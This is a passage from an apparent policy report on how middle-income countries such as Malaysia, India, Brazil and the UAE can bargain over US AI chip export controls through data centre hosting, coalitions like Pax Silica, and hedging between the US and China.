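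Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand could also use the comment period to ask the Bureau to publish the requirements for getting off the list. These might include a registry of accelerators, a certain number of inspections a year and prompt answers to American enquiries. A published standard would give the five governments a reason to spend money on enforcement and a way to show when they had met the requirements. The Bureau may still prefer to keep its discretion, particularly while Congress is watching.

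## Hosting data centres

A country can host a lot of compute and still have little influence over who uses it. Malaysia told its data centres to stop serving seven blacklisted companies, including Speedmatrix. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Malaysian law applied to the site, but the chips were American, the operator was an affiliate of a Singaporean company and the customer was Chinese.

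### Three kinds of control

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the accelerators. Location, ownership and supply each give a different government some power.

The host government can inspect a data centre, tax it, cut off its electricity or order its operator to name its customers. The operator's home government can give orders to the company wherever its machines are. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The chip supplier's government can stop deliveries, but it has less control over chips that have already arrived.

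Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, experienced the second kind of control in July 2025. After the European Union sanctioned Nayara, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services in India. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Foreign law reached an Indian company through its supplier, but access to a local court probably helped Nayara get its services back.

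The nationality of an undersea cable's owner now matters more than where the cable comes ashore. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, describe how groups of national telephone companies used to own the cables, most of which landed in a few places in the United States and Britain, so those two governments could watch the traffic. The large cloud companies now build their own cables to many more places.

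A host country can influence which foreign laws its data centres are exposed to by choosing their operators. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the data centres of three American and three Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. Countries with a history of conflict with the United States or China were much less likely to host that power's companies, even after accounting for trade. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that host governments have some choice. Malaysia has chosen operators from both countries. As Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, this gives it an alternative if either power cuts it off but exposes its sites to both countries' laws.

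### How often the three coincide

Hawkins and colleagues counted the data centre clusters of nine cloud companies that together hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 clusters had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

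According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries hosted AI data centres run by their own companies, and only the United States and China also had domestic accelerator suppliers. The count leaves out smaller local cloud companies, so it understates domestic ownership in countries such as India. It also records where chips are available but not how many there are.

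*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of operators. Drawing on public information, it lists who runs or provides cloud services for 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion.

| Operator's nationality | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
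| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Same as the host country | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown | 36% | 25% |

Domestic companies could run anywhere from 11% to 47% of the total, because the unknown share is so large. But every AI project with public information about its chips used American designs. A government that replaced a foreign operator with a local one would still depend on the United States for new chips.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could reach, either because it is on American territory or because an American company operates it. About 54% is in the United States, and American companies operate about 48% of the rest, so the total is 54% + (46% × 48%), or about 76%. This figure is rough because it uses money as a measure of computing power, Chinese data centres are probably undercounted, and the data end in 2024, before much of the recent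 building in Southeast Asia. Even where American law applies, the US government can't necessarily get whatever it wants from a data centre, since the host country may have conflicting laws.

### What a host can grant or refuse

Host governments mostly control local inputs. The table gives rough judgements of when each is useful in a negotiation.

| Input | When it gives the host most influence | Main weakness |
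|---|---|---|
| Land | When the site is close to customers, as Johor is to Singapore | Many countries have suitable land |
| Power | Before construction and at each expansion | Cutting off an existing site also hurts the local utility |
| Water | Where supplies are short | Operators can use recycled water or other cooling |
| Tax relief | Before investment, and whenever an operator imports new servers | Neighbours can match it |
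| Permits | While expensive equipment is waiting | Repeated delays put off later investors |
| Reserved capacity for local users | When it is a condition of the original approval | The operator still needs chips, and users may have to pay market prices |

Power is usually the strongest of these, mainly because delays are so expensive for operators. A host that can connect a site quickly has more to offer than one that only has cheap power. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a year's electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs roughly $1,200. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years loses about $6,000 of its value each year, so a three-month wait for a power connection costs about $1,500, more than a year's electricity.

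Singapore has used rationing to choose which data centres it hosts. It stopped approving new ones in 2019. When it resumed, it selected four of more than 20 applicants in 2023 to share about 80 megawatts, judging them partly on efficiency and economic contribution. But many companies had already gone across the border to Johor. Johor later became more selective too, rejecting nearly 30% of applications in one period of 2024 and, from late 2025, refusing the types of data centre that use the most water.

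Both governments used their position to save resources and attract better projects. Neither got the United States to change an export rule this way, and it's hard to see how they could have. If Johor refuses Microsoft a power connection, Microsoft may lobby Washington for looser rules, but it may just as easily build in Thailand. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that leverage from advantages such as cheap energy could be a "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before companies diversify.

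### The obsolescing bargain

A host country might expect to gain bargaining power once a company has built its data centre. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company can choose between countries before it invests, so governments offer it generous terms. Afterwards it can't move the mine, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the business. Chile, for example, bought into its American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971.

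In the earlier bargaining formula, the most a government can demand is $V - V^{o}$, the difference between what the company earns by staying and what it could get by leaving. Sinking money into a mine makes $V^{o}$ very small. If a company has just spent $10 billion on a mine that is worth $10 billion in operation and nothing if abandoned, it would rather give up $9 billion than leave.

Now suppose a data centre costs the same $10 billion, with $3 billion for the building and power connection and $7 billion for chips. If the operator could move the chips or sell them for $5 billion, the host could take at most $5 billion before the operator preferred to leave. Five years later, the old chips are worth little and the operator has to decide where to put $7 billion of new ones. It would accept up to about $3 billion in extra costs to avoid paying for another building elsewhere, but it would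 leave if it expected the host to take more.

Data centre operators renegotiate with host governments every few years, much sooner than mining companies do. Reliance on foreign suppliers further weakens the host's bargaining position, because a government that seized the chips could use them for a while but would struggle to get spare parts, technical support or replacements. The United States could also refuse export licences for chips going to the rest of the country.

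Export controls may help the host a little by making chips harder to move. An operator leaving Malaysia needs a Malaysian permit to re-export American AI chips and may need an American licence for the destination. But Malaysia introduced its permits to show Washington that it was a reliable partner, and delaying them for long would undermine that purpose.

Many operators rent their buildings. In Southeast Asia, companies that rent out space own 84% of data centre capacity (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). Higher taxes on buildings may therefore mostly hurt the landlord, which could be a local company such as YTL, while the foreign tenant that owns the valuable chips can leave when its lease ends.

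A host country keeps some bargaining power after data centres are built. In July 2025 Malaysia introduced new electricity prices that raised costs for large data centres by roughly a tenth or more, according to analysts at the time, but companies kept announcing projects. This is unsurprising, since on the figures above a 14% increase adds about $170 a year to the cost of running a $30,000 chip. A host can probably collect somewhat more tax or set stricter environmental rules after construction, but these are much smaller demands than asking an American company to get an export control changed.

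### Malaysia's boom and its Chinese customers

Malaysia has made one of the largest commitments to hosting data centres. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud computing investment (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). This covered 86 projects and made up 35.2% of all approved investment in the country.

The 117 projects in the trade minister's separate count have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than peninsular Malaysia's 2024 peak electricity demand of about 20,000 megawatts. Many of the projects will probably never reach full capacity, so the government's figures are a better guide to investors' plans than to compute in use.

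Much of the demand comes from China. Garcia Herrero, the chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, estimates that 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China through known owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. In both Malaysia and Thailand it is more than 45%.

Chinese companies also depend on Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero cites estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and that about two thirds of this demand goes to Southeast Asia. The region would then supply about 15% of China's computing power, which might give Malaysia some influence in Beijing. But Malaysia can't promise to keep supplying computing power now that the November 2026 rule requires licences to serve large Chinese customers.

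Banks reacted to the rule almost at once. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that lenders have asked Zankore, an Indonesian company with a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion, whether it can legally import its chips and rent them out. The lead banks have been unable to share the loan with other lenders, and Zankore has not drawn any of it. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, said banks may require borrowers to show an American licence before they can draw money for chips.

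This gives Washington leverage over projects before any chips are shipped, and a developer can lose its financing even if Washington eventually approves its application. The damage to Malaysia is still uncertain. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might not be built, but this is one person's opinion. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry was already facing questions about financing and returns.

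Borrowers across Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres from January to 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to AsiaOne. Bankers there said that lenders had become more careful but were not leaving. But almost all of that borrowing came before the rule, so the total offers little reassurance. Data centres that serve social media or online shopping may be hurt less than those that train Chinese AI models.

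Malaysia can lose bargaining power as it invests in hosting data centres, the reverse of the obsolescing bargain. Its utility has to build power lines and substations before the data centres pay for the electricity, and Southeast Asian banks have provided 31% of the syndicated loans for the region's data centres since 2023. If Chinese tenants leave, the power infrastructure and the loans will remain. American cloud companies could fill the space, but Malaysia would then have fewer possible tenants to negotiate with.

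### India's and Brazil's incentives

India offers foreign cloud companies lower taxes and separately buys compute for its own researchers and startups. Its 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to serve customers worldwide. These companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which keeps those sales taxable.

A host that grants a 21-year tax holiday gives up much of what it could gain later. That may be sensible for India, because investors remember that it changed its tax law retrospectively in 2012 after losing a court case against Vodafone, and repealed the measure only in 2021. But a government that wants chips for local users, or technology transfer, should ask for them before granting such a long exemption.

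India gets its local access through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). Private data centres, many of them Indian-owned, bid to supply accelerators, and the government pays up to 40% of eligible users' costs. By late 2025 the programme had about 38,000 accelerators, which users could rent for an average of around 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour. This gives India more influence over who uses the compute than a foreign-owned data centre built to serve customers abroad would, although the chips still come mostly from American companies.

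Brazil tried to get local access from the data centres themselves. In September 2025 it introduced a tax regime called Redata, which suspended several federal taxes on data centre equipment. In return, operators had to:

- make at least 10% of their capacity available to the Brazilian market;
- spend the equivalent of 2% of the value of their tax-exempt purchases on research and development in Brazil;
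- use renewable or other clean electricity and meet a strict limit on water use.

In a 100-megawatt AI data centre, 10% of capacity would be enough for about 7,000 H100s. Redata's condition that operators supply this share to Brazilian customers did not make the chips cheap to use, and an operator with many Brazilian customers might have met it anyway. Redata would have been most useful for sites that mainly served foreign customers.

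Taxing equipment suits data centres because operators replace their chips every few years. They need the exemption again each time they import new servers, so Brazil could check whether they had kept their promises. This partly makes up for the weakness of the obsolescing bargain. However, Redata was temporary and lapsed in February 2026 because Congress had not made it permanent in time. Companies are unlikely to accept ten-year obligations in return for a tax break that might last five months.

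Unlike India, Brazil is one of the five countries named in the November 2026 rule. In December 2025 TikTok announced an investment of more than 200 billion reais in a data centre in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, so the site may need a licence even if Brazil gets off the list. The exemption for recommender systems could cover much of TikTok's work, but not the training of ByteDance's general AI models.

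### What the United Arab Emirates gave for its chips

The United Arab Emirates has gained more access to chips by hosting data centres than any middle-income country has. In May 2025 it agreed an AI framework with the United States and announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports said the two governments were discussing up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. That November, the United States authorised up to 35,000 chips for G42, far fewer than its reported share.

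Then, in July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the Emirates from two restricted country groups and added it to A:5, the group India had joined in 2018. The Emirati government and approved companies can now get advanced chips without a licence. This meets the definition of having a say in export controls because the text of the rules changed.

The Emirates made several commitments in return. The country had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about three times Malaysia's annual economic output. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. G42 had already said it was selling its Chinese investments and replacing Chinese equipment, and Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in the company in 2024.

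Military cooperation may have mattered even more. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the upgrade to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Official explanations tend to emphasise security, so they probably understate how much the money helped.

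Hosting was part of the deal, but it can't fully explain the result. Malaysia's 117 projects have a combined maximum demand more than four times that of the Abu Dhabi campus, yet Malaysia faced a new licence requirement four months after the Emirates escaped its own. Planned capacity is a poor measure of what a country offers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Washington was rewarding capital and military help more than sites and electricity.

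The Emirates also gave up a good deal of control. Most of the chips in the 2025 proposal were for American companies, and the campus depends on American suppliers. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, should start operating in 2026. Even G42's new access is temporary. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, only G42 and its subsidiary Core42 were on the list of approved Emirati companies, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau renews it. If they lose it, they can keep running the chips they have but may struggle to replace them.

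## Joining coalitions and dealing with both great powers

Few middle-income countries can match the Emirates' investment or military help. A poorer country can instead improve its position by joining other suppliers, so that customers lose more if they all refuse to sell, or by keeping ties with both the United States and China, so that neither can cut it off completely. A coalition works well when its members control nearly all of a product's supply, but middle-income countries control far less than that in the stages of chipmaking that a few suppliers dominate. The main coalition on AI hardware, Pax Silica, is an American project, and membership did not keep Singapore off the November 2026 licence list.

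### What pooling adds

Suppose two suppliers each have 45% of a market and the elasticity of substitution is 5. The earlier price formula gives the increase in the input's cost if buyers lose one of them, and if they lose both:

$$(1-0.45)^{-1/4}-1 \approx 16\% \qquad\qquad (1-0.90)^{-1/4}-1 \approx 78\%$$

The joint threat is worth more than twice as much as the two separate threats, which add up to 32%. Buyers who lose one supplier can mostly turn to the other, but buyers who lose both have almost no other source.

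Small suppliers gain very little from pooling. Suppose Malaysia has 13% of the packaging market and two neighbours have 6% each (the neighbours' figures are invented). Three separate cut-offs would cause increases totalling 6.7%, compared with 7.5% for a joint cut-off. Southeast Asian packaging countries would need to bring in most of the other large suppliers, including Taiwan and probably China, before pooling made much difference.

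### Why blocs fall apart

Each member of a bloc can gain by leaving it. If one of the two 45% suppliers stops exporting and the other keeps selling, the second supplier's share of spending rises from 45% to 82%. Buyers that need a fixed amount of the input also spend 16% more in total. For every $100 they spent before, the second supplier's sales rise from $45 to about $95, if it has the capacity to meet the demand. It also avoids American retaliation.

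Suppliers outside a bloc can weaken it by expanding, even if no member leaves. At the same elasticity, a bloc with 99% of the market can raise costs by 216%. That falls to 78% if outsiders' share grows from 1% to 10%, and to 50% if it reaches 20%. The IMF (2026) published a similar argument about great powers, that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of their coercion if an alternative provider has even 10% of the market. So a bloc's customers can weaken it by helping a few outsiders expand, without having to replace it.

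Dividing the gains is also difficult. A supplier with 5% of the market can raise costs by only 1.3% on its own, but if it brings a bloc from 85% to 90%, it adds 17 percentage points to the cost increase the bloc can threaten. It can reasonably ask for a large reward, and so can every other member, because the bloc would lose about as much if any of them left. Members of a chip policy bloc would also want different things. Malaysia wants to get off the licence list, Vietnam wants to leave country group D:1, and India wants its chip designers to keep their access to foundries. Washington could grant one country's request in return for its leaving the bloc.

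Tin exporters had similar problems in the 1980s. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and several other producers limited their exports under an international agreement, and a manager bought surplus tin to support the price. Brazil stayed outside and rapidly expanded its mines, smugglers evaded the quotas, and can makers used more aluminium. In October 1985 the manager ran out of money, and the price roughly halved within months. The comparison is imperfect because the agreement included consuming countries and aimed at a stable price, not a political concession. But a tin bloc should be easier to run than one for packaged chips, because tin is a uniform metal with few large producers.

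### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to reduce reliance on China in the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it counted 25 signatories. Adding the European Union and the Netherlands, which takes part without having signed, brings the total to 27.

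Six of these members were middle-income on the World Bank's July 2025 list: India, the Philippines, Argentina, Paraguay, El Salvador and Kazakhstan. Mexico, Malaysia and Vietnam are not members, though they do much more of the world's server assembly or chip packaging than most of the six. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have complained about Mexico's absence.

Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with a general declaration and separate agreements between the United States and each partner. This suits Washington, but it makes Pax Silica nearly the opposite of a bargaining bloc, because the members don't negotiate together and the country they would most want concessions from is in charge.

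The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no enforceable obligations, only statements of what its signatories recognise, encourage and intend. On access to technology, it says they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", but it does not define who is trusted or how much access they will get. *Science Business* reported in *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* that when journalists asked in December 2025 what signatories would have to do, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, gave few details beyond sharing information.

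Later members of Pax Silica may have had some influence over the wording of its text. The original, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, mentioned President Trump's call for a new era of American economic diplomacy, but the version on the Lithuanian government's website does not. If European governments asked for the change, it was a small diplomatic success that didn't affect anyone's access to chips.

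Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including materials, components and manufacturing knowledge, as well as critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and AI security and resilience.

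India was the only middle-income signatory. The working groups could let Indian officials comment on American ideas before those ideas become rules, but so far the governments have only proposed the groups.

The funding is uncertain too. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had provided or officials had spent. A separate project in Panama, worth up to $50 million, would use AI to verify cargo. Bean reports that its second phase could include India and Indonesia, although Indonesia is not a Pax Silica member. Bean also reports that the tracking data could help enforce controls on AI chips. For Indonesia, taking part might be a cheap way to show Washington where its chips go.

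Joining Pax Silica may also limit what else a country can join. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August, which would tell governments that they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. The wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers with no link to China.

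Beijing also objects. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". A country that joins mainly to please Washington must therefore weigh some risk to its trade with China against fairly vague benefits.

### What members have received

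India was not invited to the launch of Pax Silica, and Indian commentators worried that it had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. In January 2026 the American ambassador said that India would be invited, and it signed on 20 February, the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, argues that Pax Silica was always more about AI than chips, and is a way to spread American technology and contain China's. India is a huge market for American technology, which probably mattered more to its invitation than its packaging plants did. India and the United States had also just reached an interim trade deal.

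Bhandari contrasts Pax Silica's promise of access with the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put India among the countries whose chip imports it would cap. But the Trump administration had stopped enforcing that rule nine months before India signed Pax Silica. India's older defence ties with the United States probably explain why it escaped the November 2026 licence requirement. It is therefore hard to identify any chips that India received because of Pax Silica.

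The Philippines signed in April 2026 and agreed to develop an industrial zone of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila. The plan includes chip packaging, mineral processing and AI data centres. If companies build there, the Philippines could do more advanced work than it does now. But Bean wrote in mid-2026 that the partnerships with companies still needed to be finalised.

In May, the head of the Philippine government agency developing the site said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. If the Philippine account is right, the government used its position as host to protect its authority over the site before construction, when a host has the most influence.

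The potential harms to local people are clearer than the benefits. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) cites government estimates that the zone could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project, partly because it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Their opposition could delay the factories even if investors commit to them.

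Singapore is a rich country, but its experience is the clearest test of whether membership of Pax Silica protects a country from chip controls. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the United States imposed the new licence requirement on it. The United States could have exempted members but chose not to.

Singapore was restricted despite belonging to Pax Silica, but there are two reasons not to read too much into this. Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the diversion scandal, is based in Singapore, so an exemption would have been embarrassing. And the State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule. Membership might still help Singapore get licences quickly or leave the list early, but it plainly isn't enough to prevent restrictions.

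| Member | What it was offered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Access for "trusted partners"; a place in the working groups | No licence requirement under the November rule, probably because of its older defence ties |
| Philippines | An industrial zone with foreign investment | A site and a plan, but no finalised company partnerships as of mid-2026 |
| Singapore | Access for "trusted partners"; a place in the working groups | New licence requirement |
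| United Arab Emirates | Access for "trusted partners"; a place in the working groups | Much easier access since July, mostly because of military help and investment |

None of the six middle-income members was on the list of five countries, but this is weak evidence that membership helps. The Bureau associated the five with diversion, and Argentina or Paraguay would have been unlikely choices anyway. Kazakhstan, like Vietnam, was in country group D:1 in 2023. If it still is, it needs licences despite having signed.

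### Keeping ties with both powers

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some middle powers can gain influence from the rivalry between the United States and China. These "technological swing states" have enough technical ability to be useful and enough freedom to deal with both sides. Advanced AI models are hard to understand even for their developers, so the two rivals can't easily check each other's claims about them. A third country with trusted institutions could test systems, certify them or translate between the two countries' rules. Tran compares this with drug regulation, where officials approve medicines through trials without always knowing exactly how the medicines work.

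Tran develops the theory by comparing South Korea, Singapore and India, and identifies three strategies: delaying the choice of a side, aligning with one power on only some issues, and helping rival powers agree on common standards. India's approach resembles the second. Bhandari expects India to avoid relying too heavily on American technology, and thinks that if India excludes Chinese companies from AI, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

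Three capable states are a narrow basis for a general theory, and only India is a middle-income country. All three have joined Pax Silica, which makes them less convincing as examples of states between two blocs. Tran's argument is mainly about influence over AI governance. It applies less well to export controls, because an accelerator's computing power is easy to calculate from its specifications. A trusted inspector could be useful for checking how customers use rented accelerators, which is much harder to observe.

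Malaysia briefly tried to use Chinese hardware as an alternative. On 19 May 2025, deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks on Huawei the next day, and the trade ministry said the project was private and had no government endorsement. If the units were single Ascend 910C chips, they would have matched about 2,300 H100s.

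Less than a week earlier, the United States had warned that using some Ascend chips could violate its export controls, because they had probably been made with American technology. The foreign direct product rule can therefore threaten a country's alternative to American chips as well as its supply of them. Malaysia retreated too quickly for anyone to learn whether Huawei could have delivered. The episode may have reminded Washington that Malaysia had another possible supplier, but it produced no visible concession, and the permit for re-exports followed two months later.

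### When rivalry helps a country in between

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, model the general problem. Two hegemons, the United States and China, first decide how far to restrict sales to each other. Each then threatens to cut off other countries unless they make payments or political concessions, or change where they buy. Allies can use only one hegemon's technology. "Boundary" countries can use both, and with prices held fixed, their profit has the form

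$$\Pi = m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,(x_1^2+x_2^2) - Kx_1x_2$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of American and Chinese technology bought, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the value to the buyer of the first unit of each, minus its price. The number $\kappa$ reflects how quickly extra units become less useful. The number $K$ is zero if the two technologies do unrelated jobs and positive if one can replace the other.

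Suppose $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both 10 and $\kappa$ is 1. A country that uses only one technology earns 50. If $K$ is zero, it earns 100 with both, so each hegemon can threaten it with a loss of 50, and the country keeps nothing if both demand the maximum. If $K$ is 0.5, it earns 67 with both, but losing either would reduce its earnings by only 17, so it keeps 33 even if both demand the maximum. A country with two similar suppliers is less productive than one with two different suppliers, but it is much harder to coerce.

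The United States can undo part of this by making Chinese technology worse, for example by denying China advanced chips. If $m_2$ falls from 10 to 6, the country earns 51 with both technologies and only 18 with the Chinese one alone. Losing American technology would now reduce its earnings by 33, twice as much as before, and the amount it keeps after meeting both demands falls from 33 to about 17. Clayton and colleagues call this policy "containment" and find it more likely when the hegemons' products are close substitutes.

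Containment isn't always bad for the countries in between. If Washington asks Malaysia to buy fewer Chinese products while Beijing asks it to buy more, the two demands partly cancel out. Each great power may also improve its offer to gain influence. When the great powers accommodate each other instead, their demands can add up, and the countries in between may be worse off. Malaysia and Indonesia therefore have some reason to worry about a US-China deal on chips as well as the rivalry.

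Keeping ties with both powers is probably harder than the model implies, because the model assumes that neither hegemon can make its offer depend on whether a country accepts the other's. The draft State Department letter would have imposed roughly that condition by making Pax Silica incompatible with some rival groups. The November 2026 rule also makes an operator's access to American chips depend on how much it serves large Chinese customers. Keeping both ties is especially hard while Huawei can't make enough accelerators to meet China's own demand.

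### Strategies for middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies. The last column below gives rough judgements about countries that mainly package chips, assemble servers or host data centres.

| Strategy | Example and main cost, according to Chatham House | Prospects for these countries |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands in lithography; needs large investment and a good guess about future demand | Weak until they own more of the plants and technology |
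| Align with one superpower | The United Arab Emirates; exposed if that power's priorities change | Good for quick access, but few can negotiate Emirati terms |
| Share resources with other countries | The European Union; needs trust and discipline | Possible for buying compute or checking shipments |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan; needs expertise and can make every supplier suspicious | Easier for AI models than for advanced chips |

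Chatham House says countries that align should get written guarantees of access and specify when either side may suspend them. The Pax Silica declaration has neither, so a government that wants them would have to negotiate its own agreement. Chatham House also recommends that governments be able to block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, citing Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind as a warning. That power would do little for most packaging plants in middle-income countries, because foreign companies built them, but it could matter for a chip designer such as SkyeChip.

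A more ambitious proposal from Brookings is for Europe, Japan and South Korea to start a coalition for AI in factories and infrastructure, with other countries joining later. Its members would bargain together, mainly using their power as customers. Public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so a binding promise to spend part of that on shared projects would give companies a reason to invest.

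To prevent defection, the proposal would also give members shared compute and access to each other's public contracts only while they kept contributing. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single country could block them. Brookings compares Airbus, which had a company, capital and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had standards committees but no product that any one party was responsible for. By that comparison, Pax Silica looks more like Gaia-X so far.

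Middle-income countries are mostly absent from the plan, although Brookings names India as a possible later member. They might still have something to offer, because under the plan, contributing energy earns a right to shared infrastructure. Malaysia, for example, could provide land and power for a shared data centre in return for a fixed share of the centre's computing capacity. The chips would still be American, and Brookings expects that Washington might respond to such a coalition by putting conditions on them.

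According to the forum post *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in January 2026 that people working on AI safety should stop steering middle powers towards global governance and focus on those countries' national interests. But in an interview with Reed, he proposed that allied democracies work as a coalition to build their own frontier models, for about $500 billion over four years.

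That is 400 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, and a club of allied democracies would probably leave out Vietnam and perhaps others. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that middle powers should first pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to frontier AI. This would cost far less, and the price formula suggests it could be powerful if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea acted together. But Brookings advises against using those supplies to apply pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation. The Dutch negotiations over ASML suggest that governments with real chokepoints agree with Brookings. A country that does conventional packaging would add little to such a bloc in any case.

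Others doubt that middle powers have enough in common to work together. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, thinks they lack the shared ideology needed for a lasting movement. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* argues that their interests often diverge and that having more influence individually doesn't mean they will act together. These objections are stronger against a broad political bloc than against a contract to buy accelerators jointly, because the buyers need only agree on a specification and a price.

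### BRICS and ASEAN

BRICS includes Brazil, India and Indonesia as well as China, Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance that called for wider access to the technology, but the statement did not create a shared stock of chips. President Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on countries that sided with what he called the group's anti-American policies.

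A shared BRICS data centre would also struggle to use American accelerators, because the November 2026 limit on serving Chinese companies covers Russian and Iranian ones too. Chinese chips would avoid that limit, but they are scarce and carry other legal risks. India has better access to American chips than Brazil or Indonesia, so it has the least reason to risk that access for a BRICS project.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) looks more promising because four of the five countries on the licence list are members. But its record in trade negotiations is discouraging. In April 2025 its economic ministers jointly ruled out retaliation against Trump's tariffs, and most of the larger members then negotiated separately with Washington and ended up with rates of 19% or 20%. Malaysia made its promise to follow American export controls at an ASEAN summit it was chairing. During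 Malaysia's year as chair, ASEAN also worked on a framework for an integrated semiconductor supply chain, but this aimed to attract investment and ease trade, not to restrict exports.

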